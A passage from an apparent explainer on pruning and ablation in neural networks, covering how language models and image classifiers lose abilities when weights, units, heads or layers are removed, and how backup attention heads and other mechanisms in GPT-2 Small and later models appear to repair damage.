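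Engineers can also remove whole layers. ShortGPT measures the cosine of the angle between the residual stream vectors before and after each layer, and removes the layers that change the stream least. But a layer that makes only a small change can still determine the model's answer. Suppose the stream is (10, 0.1) and the answer depends on whether the second number is positive. A layer that subtracts 0.2 from that number reverses the answer, yet the cosine is 0.9998, so the layer looks dispensable. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) instead ranked layers by how much accuracy fell without them. This worked better, but the results depended heavily on which task supplied the calibration questions, so the layer that matters least on one set of questions may matter more on another.

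### How much can go

*AutoAssumption* (2026) compares pruning methods on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. With Wanda and no retraining, perplexity was 5.70 after the removal of 10% of the weights and 6.39 after 40%. Accuracy on seven tasks fell from an average of 60.4% to 55.2% with half the weights gone. Three of these tasks have two possible answers:

| Task | Intact | Half removed by Wanda | Half removed by magnitude |
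|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 76.7% | 71.7% | 56.4% |
| Judging whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 67.1% | 57.0% | 58.8% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 70.2% | 67.6% | 58.6% |
| Average of all seven tasks | 60.4% | 55.2% | 48.2% |

After pruning with Wanda, the model keeps 79% of its average lead over guessing on these seven tasks. Its average score is 91% of what it was before pruning, but that figure overstates the ability it keeps, because guessing would score about 36%. The losses are uneven. The model loses 13% of its lead on pronouns and 59% on judging whether one text follows from another, a task on which magnitude pruning did slightly less harm.

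Larger models may tolerate more pruning. *D²Prune* (2026) removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-70B, a model ten times the size of LLaMA-2-7B, and the pruned model scored higher than the intact one on a set of tasks. *SimDiff* (2026), which drops whole layers, reports that LLaMA-2-7B kept over 91% of its performance at a pruning ratio of 25%.

### What fails when whole layers go

These results come mostly from multiple-choice tasks. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers the intact models had written. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tasks but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write a solution, program or summary.

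The researchers then tried to restore one ability in the pruned models as fully as possible. They adjusted all the remaining weights using worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested the models on new problems from the same set. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Even much more retraining may not close the gap. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) trained pruned models on 126 billion tokens, after which they did about as well as before pruning on tests of core knowledge but much worse on mathematics and coding.

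Long reasoning can fail after even less pruning. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, declined gradually, but its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems that take thousands of tokens to solve, dropped sharply with one layer removed and was near zero with 10% removed. With a single layer removed, another model correctly identified 17 as the prime number it needed for one problem, then repeated the same statement about divisibility by 17 over and over. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked examples helped but did not restore the ability to benefit from longer reasoning.

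Removing layers can make a model fail at long chains of reasoning even if those layers contained no mechanism for reasoning, because small errors accumulate over many steps. If a solution takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99.99% of the time, it completes the whole chain in about 90% of attempts. If damage lowers the accuracy of each step to 99.9%, it completes only about 37%. Such a small change in the accuracy of a single step would barely affect scores on a multiple-choice test.

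Shrestha and colleagues found that compounding errors could not be the whole explanation. They asked models questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and examined only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered accuracy on 200 of these problems. Removing particular layers also made Qwen write programs with unmatched brackets. Pruning had damaged basic skills, though the most important layers differed between models.

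Part of the gap between choosing answers and writing them comes from the scoring. A model that has lost all its knowledge can still get a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing, but almost no open questions. When Wang and Bagci recalculated the results of Shrestha and colleagues so that guessing scored zero, the gap in retained performance shrank from between 27 and 40 percentage points to between 6 and 25.

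### Why survival is weak evidence

When engineers prune the parts of a network that matter least, its continued performance is only weak evidence about how it stores information. Suppose a network stores 1,000 facts, each in its own unit, and has another 1,000 units that do nothing. Removing the idle units has no effect, even though storage is completely localized. Removing half of all the units at random would erase about half the facts.

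A distributed network can tolerate the same pruning. In the earlier memory with 1,000 inputs, many weights are close to zero because the contributions from different patterns partly cancel. Removing a random half of the weights makes errors about 200 times as common, but removing the smallest half only about doubles them. Pruning therefore works well in both designs, and in both it works better when the weights are chosen than when they are removed at random.

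Wang and Bagci measured the size of that advantage in eight language models, damaging them in several ways and correcting the scores for guessing. In the most sensitive model, removing only 0.46% of the weights at random lowered the average score by 5%. With Wanda, a 5% drop always took at least 17% of the weights. Even the most robust model lost 92% of its score when 24% of its weights were removed at random, whereas the same loss took up to 75% with Wanda. These models could not survive losing half their weights at random, which is what people may imagine when they hear that a language model can lose half its weights.

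The same contrast appears with attention heads. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed 471 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, chosen because the model could predict text without them. The pruned model was still a reasonable language model, whereas removing the same number of heads at random severely damaged it. Even with the chosen removals, the model could reproduce far fewer of the passages it had memorised, a loss that a general score would miss. The choice of what to remove matters less consistently for whole layers. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) notes that random removal can be "surprisingly competitive" in large models.

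Retraining can erase the difference between good and bad choices of what to prune. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) removed 25 to 50% of the filters (sets of weights applied at every point in an image) from image classifiers. After fine-tuning, networks that had lost random filters performed as well as those pruned with the best methods of the time. The final score therefore measured what the pruned network could learn rather than how the original network had stored its knowledge.

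Removing a layer may also do little harm because signals can bypass it. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) compared two kinds of image classifier, VGG and residual networks. In VGG, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, and deleting any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. A residual network also has skip connections, which carry each layer's input past it, like a transformer's residual stream. Deleting a single layer from this network usually had little effect. With three such layers, a signal can go through or around each one, giving eight possible paths. Deleting a layer leaves four of these paths intact, whereas in VGG it breaks the only path. This comparison does not depend on whether the knowledge inside a layer is localized or distributed. In a transformer, self-repair may also hide part of the damage.

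### Memorising networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, avoided two of these problems by removing units in random order without retraining. They trained image classifiers of the same design on correctly labelled data and on data in which they had shuffled some or all of the labels among the images, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck". A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising them, since they follow no pattern.

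Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy on their training images much sooner, as units were removed, than networks trained on correct labels. Robustness also differed among 200 networks that were all trained on correct labels. The five that did best on new images withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst.

Morcos and colleagues suggested that a memorising network uses more of its capacity, so removing a randomly chosen unit is more likely to harm its performance. McClelland's 1986 analysis also attributed a memory's robustness to its spare capacity. The result could therefore reflect a difference in how much of their capacity the networks used, even if neither stored its knowledge in a more distributed way than the other.

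Further experiments used *dropout*, a training method that switches off a random fraction of the units at each step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a memorising network could withstand dropout by copying information to just enough other units. As predicted, classifiers trained on shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the proportion of missing units reached the fraction used in training, and then declined quickly. Networks trained on correct labels declined more slowly beyond that point. Judd and Munro's network had also developed copies when its units were unreliable.

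Morcos and colleagues then asked whether the most specialised units were the most important. They measured a unit's *class selectivity* as (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is its average activity for the class that activates it most and *b* is its average over all other classes. A unit with averages of 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the harm caused by removing a unit (0.095). In a classifier of small photographs, the correlation was negative (−0.428), so more selective units tended to matter less. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network.

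### One unit and one kind of scene

Morcos and colleagues had measured a unit's importance by its effect on performance over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) looked at each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50%.

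The average hides these losses because it covers 365 classes. If accuracy on one class falls by 23 percentage points and nothing else changes, the average falls by only 0.06 points.

Many of the drops were probably too large to be due to chance, although some of the 365 classes would get worse by chance. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images for each class of scene. If removing a unit changes the result on a tenth of them, with gains and losses equally likely, the typical change for a class is about two percentage points, and the largest drop among all the classes is about six or seven. More than half the units in one layer caused a drop above 10% in some class. The damaged classes also made sense given what the units responded to, which would be unlikely if the drops were accidents.

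Zhou and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity predicted its importance when they measured importance as the largest loss of accuracy in any one class. They also confirmed that selectivity predicted the effect on overall accuracy poorly. The two teams' measurements were therefore compatible, but the lack of an overall effect had been a poor reason to dismiss selective units.

The bed unit resembles the property units in the Jets and Sharks network. It represents beds locally but contributes to several kinds of scene, and each scene also depends on other units. Zhou and colleagues measured this spread by removing the units that mattered most to accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered that class's accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units had almost no effect. Knowledge of a scene was spread over several units, but very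 unevenly across the layer.

Removing a selective unit can damage a trained network even if the network could have learned its task without selective units. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out that removing single units therefore cannot show whether networks need to learn selective ones. They instead penalised selectivity during training. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need to learn selective units and sometimes performed better without them. Networks trained on the same task can therefore differ in how they respond to the loss of a single unit.

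### What compression removes first

Pruning many weights can also harm particular classes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning, removing the smallest weights gradually during training. They counted the classes whose accuracy had changed significantly more or less than the average:

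| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

One test in 20 would pass the significance threshold by chance, so about 50 classes would appear affected even if pruning harmed all classes equally. The count of 68 is therefore weak evidence of selective harm, but the counts at higher pruning levels are far too large to be due to chance. Some classes did better than average and others worse, and the losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains.

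Hooker and colleagues also identified images on which pruned networks usually gave a different answer from intact ones. These images were difficult even for intact networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. People who examined a sample judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label and that 44% required a fine distinction, such as one between two kinds of crab. Both figures were 9% for other images. Some of the knowledge that pruning seemed to erase was therefore never clearly present in the intact networks.

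Wang and Bagci found a similar pattern in language models. To control for what each model knew, they tested only facts that the intact model had answered correctly, and counted how often the answers appeared in a large collection of training text. Rare answers disappeared first. The correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions, but only 0.08 for codes that the model could copy from the question. This suggests that rarity affects recall and not the ability to write an unusual answer.

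Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They sorted questions by how well known their subjects were and found that compressed models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones. Wang and Bagci noted that a question about an obscure subject can have a common answer, which a model may guess correctly.

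An invented example shows how guessing could reverse the result. Suppose a model correctly answers 100 questions about obscure people, 50 from knowledge and 50 by guessing common answers, and 400 questions about famous people, all from knowledge. Compression destroys half of its knowledge of obscure people and 40% of its knowledge of famous people, but doesn't affect its guesses. The model keeps 75% of its correct answers about obscure people and 60% of those about famous people, so its knowledge of obscure people appears to survive better, although it lost a larger share of that knowledge. Wang and Bagci did not test this explanation on the other team's data, so the disagreement is unresolved.

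They explain the order of losses by proposing that damage overturns the least secure answers first. For each task, they measured how strongly the intact model preferred the right answer to the best wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in all eight models, and the margin accounted for a median of 63% of the variation between tasks. A task with twice the margin was roughly a quarter as fragile. Bullinaria had given a similar explanation for the regular words that survived damage in his networks. If this explanation is right, a model can lose rare facts or difficult tasks without having a separate store for them.

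Short-answer tasks also failed in a similar order under different kinds of damage. Wang and Bagci added noise to the weights, removed random weights, silenced random units and dropped random layers. Within a model, the orders of failure had a median correlation of 0.90. Pruning and quantization, which stores weights less precisely, produced nearly the same order. Longer tasks such as programming followed it less consistently.

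This agreement is only weak evidence for Lashley's equipotentiality, because scattered damage is a poor test of whether location matters. Wang and Bagci also removed a block of consecutive layers near the end of each model, but only three models gave enough data. In two, the order of losses agreed less well with the order under noise (correlations of 0.53 and 0.54), and in the third there was no agreement. This suggests that concentrated damage can produce a different pattern, though three models are too few to settle the question.

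A nearly unchanged average can hide selective losses. Wu and colleagues found that after mild compression, a model wrongly answered 22 to 35% of the factual questions it had previously answered correctly, although standard scores changed little. They saw the same effect in a test of gender stereotypes about occupations. In one compressed model, stereotyped choices became about six percentage points more common in sentences about men and four points less common in sentences about women, so the overall score hardly changed.

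## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small

The best-documented case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how these heads complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases.

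### How the model finds the name

One way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The heads do something similar. Several heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has appeared before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the last position in the text, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three *name movers* then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within it, both counted from zero, so the name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

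To find the heads that act directly on the output, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with the output it produced on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They held all the other heads at their original outputs, so any fall in the margin had to come from that head's direct effect. They then examined what the name movers' weights do to a name the head attends to. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

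The same search turned up two *negative heads*, 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to names but lower their scores. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that 10.7 does this in ordinary text too. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's score, which stops the model from completing "All's fair in love and" with another "love". This improves the model's predictions overall, but in the sentence about Mary it lowers the right answer's score.

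### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with other names, which preserved the grammatical information but removed the identity of the name. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search on the damaged model, the main contributors were now heads that had contributed little before. They called eight of these heads *backup name movers*.

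Wang and colleagues chose eight backup heads that had no other known role in the task and whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they described as arbitrary. Only four behave much like name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with zero ablation and a narrower set of sentences, on which the intact margin was 2.57. They compared the loss from removing heads together with the sum of the losses from removing each head alone:

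| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group of heads does little damage as long as the other remains. Removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas for random sets of 11 heads the combined damage is close to that sum.

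Unlike the two units in the rose and steak network, which only seemed to cover for each other, these heads really do change what they do, as their direct contributions to the margin show:

| | Intact model | Without name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Total margin, including other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

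The remaining heads compensated for about 2.28 of the 2.52 that the name movers had supplied. The backups accounted for only half of this, and much of the rest probably came from the two negative heads, which had less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation on this task to the negative heads, though they measured it somewhat differently.

They also found that when a name mover copies a name, the backups attend to that name less and the negative heads attend to it more. Without the name movers, the backups therefore copy "Mary" more strongly and the negative heads suppress it less. The trigger for the backups is less clear. Most of them hardly changed when only the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that directly raises Mary's score, was removed from their input.

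Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters by removing the name movers and holding the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, possibly because other heads adjusted in turn.

### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

Removing one backup head from the intact model does little, so an ordinary ablation study would not reveal it. Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation*, removes each candidate head once with the name movers in place and once without them. The head's score is the second effect minus the first.

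They measure the effect of a removal by how it changes the logits of all possible next tokens. If *v* is the change in a token's logit and *p* is its probability in the intact model, the effect is the average of (*v* − *v̄*)² weighted by *p*, where *v̄* is the weighted average change. Subtracting *v̄* removes any change that all tokens share, which would not affect the predictions.

Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 80% and "John" 20%. If removing a head lowers Mary's logit by 0.1 and leaves John's unchanged, the effect is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0016. If removing the same head after the name movers are gone lowers Mary's logit by 0.5, the effect is 0.04, and the head's score is the difference, 0.0384. A head that lowers Mary's logit by 0.5 in both cases scores zero, even if it is important.

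Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight known backups fell in the ranking. They report the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate of importance in the intact model | 0.665 |
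| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Tendency to be active with the name movers, intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name, intact model | 0.96 |

The main comparison is between 0.941 and 0.665, but the last two rows show that the intact model does contain some information about which heads are backups. Part of those two methods' success comes from position, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. Within those layers, conditional co-ablation still scores 0.91, while the other two methods fall to 0.78 and 0.79.

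The ranking depends on removing the name movers specifically. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them harmed task performance and changed the output. Removing these groups instead gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the backups were not simply responding to any disturbance of that size.

Only four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups, even with the right heads removed. The other four may also be backups, because the original list had an arbitrary cut-off. Fixing the outputs of the eight top-ranked heads at their values in the intact model removed 0.90 of the margin, more than doing the same with the eight known backups.

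### Completing the circuit

Wang and colleagues had attributed the task to a *circuit* of 26 heads, including the backups. One way to test this is to ablate all the other heads and see whether the model still performs the task. This test can miss backups, because if a model has two identical routes to the answer and needs only one, a circuit that contains a single route will pass. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the results.

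Gong and colleagues used this comparison to test their selection. They define a circuit's incompleteness as the difference between how much the circuit loses without the name movers and how much the full model loses without them. A circuit without backups had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The circuit with the known backups had an incompleteness of 0.30.

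Low incompleteness does not prove that the circuit contains the right heads. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers are removed, without subtracting their earlier effect, reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, but only one of the eight heads chosen was a known backup. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers together with either the heads they had selected or the known backups. On a typical sentence, the two resulting margins differed by 0.99, only a little better than the 1.24 for random heads.

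### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a part that does nothing. Their proof constructs an example, which amounts to a model whose margin is

*m* + (1 − *m*)*b*.

Here *m* is 1 when the main part is present and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the backup's activity, which is 1 unless someone removes the backup. A third part also has an activity of 1 but does not appear in the formula.

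| Removed | Margin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Backup | 1 |
| Irrelevant part | 1 |
| Main part | 1 |
| Main part and backup | 0 |
| Main part and irrelevant part | 1 |

In the intact model, removing either the backup or the irrelevant part doesn't change the output. Small changes to the backup's activity don't change it either, because the formula multiplies *b* by 1 − *m*, which is zero. Any score based only on a part's own activity and the effects of slightly changing or removing it must therefore be the same for both parts. Removing the main part first distinguishes them, because the output then depends on the backup but not on the irrelevant part.

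A pruning method based on such a score could delete the backup as useless. Test performance would stay the same, but the model would no longer be protected against losing the main part.

The proof shows that such cases are possible, but not that they are common. GPT-2 Small's backups are not fully dormant, since together they add 0.57 to the intact model's margin. The proof also does not cover methods that compare heads with one another or examine what they attend to, and those methods found the backups.

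### Spare parts or shared storage

The sentence supplies the name "Mary", so this task does not test recall of a stored fact. The model's weights store a way of finding and copying the right name. A few heads do most of the final copying, and when they are removed, a partly identifiable group of other heads does more of it. Redundancy among localized parts explains this at least as well as distributed storage does. If each head held a small, independent share of the ability, the losses from removing all 11 heads would add up.

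Evidence that doesn't rely on ablation also points to localized functions. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified heads from their weights alone. It classified all three name movers as heads that copy names and both negative heads as heads that suppress them.

Storage may still be distributed within a single head. A name mover head has about 200,000 weights and uses the same weights to copy almost any name. This resembles the mix of local modules and distributed patterns that Hinton and colleagues expected.

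The division between main and backup heads is also not entirely clear-cut. With all 11 heads removed, the margin is still 1.27, about half its original size, and the model gets 71% of the sentences right. Wang and colleagues also found that their 26-head circuit was incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would best expose what the circuit was missing, and for some sets the circuit's margin differed from the full model's by as much as 3.09.

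The backup heads are also active when no other head has been ablated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed them copying names in ordinary text. When they gave the backup heads the same input that the name movers receive, the backup heads began to copy names on the indirect object identification task too. Two heads can look redundant on one narrow type of sentence even if they do different jobs across all text. Wang and colleagues similarly argued that training is unlikely to produce perfect duplicates.

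They suggested that the backups arose because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which would favour a network that can work with missing parts. Judd and Munro's networks, and those of Morcos and colleagues, appeared to develop copies under such conditions. But McDougall and colleagues found weaker versions of the negative heads' behaviour in models trained without dropout, so at least that part of the compensation does not require dropout.

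Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, independently reproduced the backup behaviour and tried to predict the effect of removing new combinations of the main name movers, backup heads and negative heads. Predictions that assumed a fixed effect for each head had an average error of 0.486 in the margin. Allowing the three groups to influence one another reduced the error to 0.395. An interaction between the main name movers and the negative heads was enough to produce the whole improvement, so the result confirms that the heads depend on one another but does not show that this dependence involves the backups.

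Researchers also disagree somewhat about which backups respond. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensating heads oppose the name movers even in the intact model. They found no measurable response in heads 10.1 and 10.6, which are among the four backups that most resemble name movers. But Gong and colleagues saw the direct contribution of 10.6 rise from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues altered only two of the three name movers, which may explain the difference.

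### Other models and tasks

Parts of the circuit also appear in related models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found name mover heads and one active negative head in the larger GPT-2 Medium, and traced part of the circuit to a more general routine for copying from a list of options. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists four name mover heads and one negative head in Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 Small. Neither result establishes that these models have backup heads.

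Gong and colleagues could check their method against known backup heads only in GPT-2 Small. In that model, they also removed each of four kinds of head, including the name movers, and measured compensation directly by holding each remaining head in turn at the output it had before the removal. The method's scores agreed with these measurements in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

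They also studied eight other models on repeated sequences, which *induction heads* continue by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten heads that conditional co-ablation had selected. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four heads along with ten random ones. In three models, however, removing the four along with the ten next-strongest induction heads did even more damage, so the selected heads were not clearly better candidates for backups than other heads that already do the same job. Rushing and Nanda had the informal impression that later heads do not compensate for lost induction heads.

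Some tasks may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits that process animacy, the distinction between living and nonliving things, in four models. Each circuit reproduced at least 85% of its model's performance on the task. Once each circuit was removed, the same search found no replacement that reproduced even 0.05%. The search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

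## Why language models seem to repair themselves

In GPT-2 Small, which was trained with dropout, backup heads compensate for lost components on one narrow kind of sentence. Researchers have since found similar compensation in larger models, on other tasks, and in models trained without dropout, but they disagree about what it is. Other components may take over the lost component's function, they may stop counteracting a component that is no longer there, or the ablation itself may create the appearance of repair.

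### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and measured each layer's influence on the logit of the token the model rated most likely.

They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect, which is the change in the logit once later layers have responded to the ablation. They measured the total effect with resample ablation at the last position in the text. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large if later layers depended on the ablated layer, because ablating that layer would disrupt them too.

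When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt, the heads in layer 20 contributed much more than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical serpent that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Several late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call *erasure*. When an attention layer that raised the token's score was removed, these MLP layers lowered the score less.

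In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention contributed more of the response after ablations in earlier layers, while almost all of it came from reduced erasure after ablations in layer 23. At layer 23, a straight line relating direct effect to compensation accounted for 92% of the variation. This percentage measures how consistently compensation followed direct effect, not how much of the lost logit was restored.

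The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause of self-repair, although Wang and colleagues had suggested it as the cause in GPT-2. It is unclear why a model would learn to repair itself, because nobody removes layers from a language model in normal use, and keeping spare components for that event would waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that learning itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that can work without it.

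The Hydra effect also doesn't show that the model stores facts in several places. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers only at the last position, where attention heads collect information from earlier in the text. If two attention layers could fetch the same fact from a single store, ablating one of them would also produce the Hydra effect.

### Measuring repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text by ablating single attention heads. They defined it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

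Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, across a million tokens of its training text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, and so did heads in other models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. When the same head was ablated, changes later in the model restored almost nothing on some tokens. On others, they restored more than the head had contributed, so the correct token's score ended up higher than before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a process this irregular had a single explanation.

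Self-repair even appeared in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or MLP layer could have compensated. The cause is LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before the model converts it into logits. The output of a head that supports the right token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides what remains by a smaller number, which makes every other contribution larger.

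A small change in scale can matter because it applies to the whole logit. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, its nearest rival has 14, and the head contributes 0.5 to the right token:

| | Right token | Rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.00 | 14.00 | 1.00 |
| Head removed, same scale | 14.50 | 14.00 | 0.50 |
| Head removed, everything rescaled by 1.02 | 14.79 | 14.28 | 0.51 |

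The right token's logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so rescaling appears to repair more than half of the loss. But it also raises the rival token's logit, so the margin between them is hardly better than without rescaling. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which cannot change their order, so it cannot restore the right answer if the ablation has put another token ahead of it.

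Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and over the tokens where each head mattered most. They treated the number as a rough indication. To avoid extreme values, they had limited each share to between 0% and 100%, and raising negative shares to zero can only raise the average. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, not of the repair, so if later changes restored half of a head's direct effect, rescaling would account for 60% of the repair.

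Another part of the self-repair came from individual units in MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later unit subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda called this *anti-erasure*. They gave no overall share for it because small changes in the experiment could alter the result, but a few units often contributed a lot. When they ablated one head of Llama-7B, the unit that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

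Different units helped most on different texts. In a smaller model, no unit was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Picking the strongest few out of thousands of units also exaggerates their importance, because about 40% of the units in the layer changed slightly and many of these changes cancelled out.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is less irregular than it looks, because later components respond to an important component all the time and an ablation only changes what they respond to. To test this, the researchers varied the strength of that component's signal instead of deleting it.

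Researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two units, which the researchers call the *core*, accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

Suppose a core unit has an activity of 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 5, carries no information about which statement the model has read. For the true statement, Ahmad and colleagues would call an activity of 8 a *dose* of 1 (the core's normal signal), 5 a dose of 0 (no signal) and 2 a dose of −1 (the reversed signal).

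At each dose, they measured what a later component contributed to the logit margin between the right and wrong answers. They did this by swapping the component's activity for the value it would have on the partner statement, with the partner's core set to the matching dose, and recording how far the margin fell. A negative contribution means that the component favours the wrong answer. They found that the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

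*E* = own + gain × dose.

"Own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the gain is how strongly the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative gain a *counterweight*, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and one with a positive gain a *relay*, because it passes the core's signal on.

The strongest counterweight in the Qwen model is a unit with an own contribution of −1.79 and a gain of −1.16. The fitted line gives these values:

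| Dose | Core's signal | Unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −2.95 |
| 0 | Absent | −1.79 |
| −1 | Reversed | −0.63 |

Removing the core's signal makes this unit favour the wrong answer less strongly, which raises its contribution by 1.16. An ordinary ablation study would count this rise as compensation, although the unit still favours the wrong answer and the gain was already active in the intact model.

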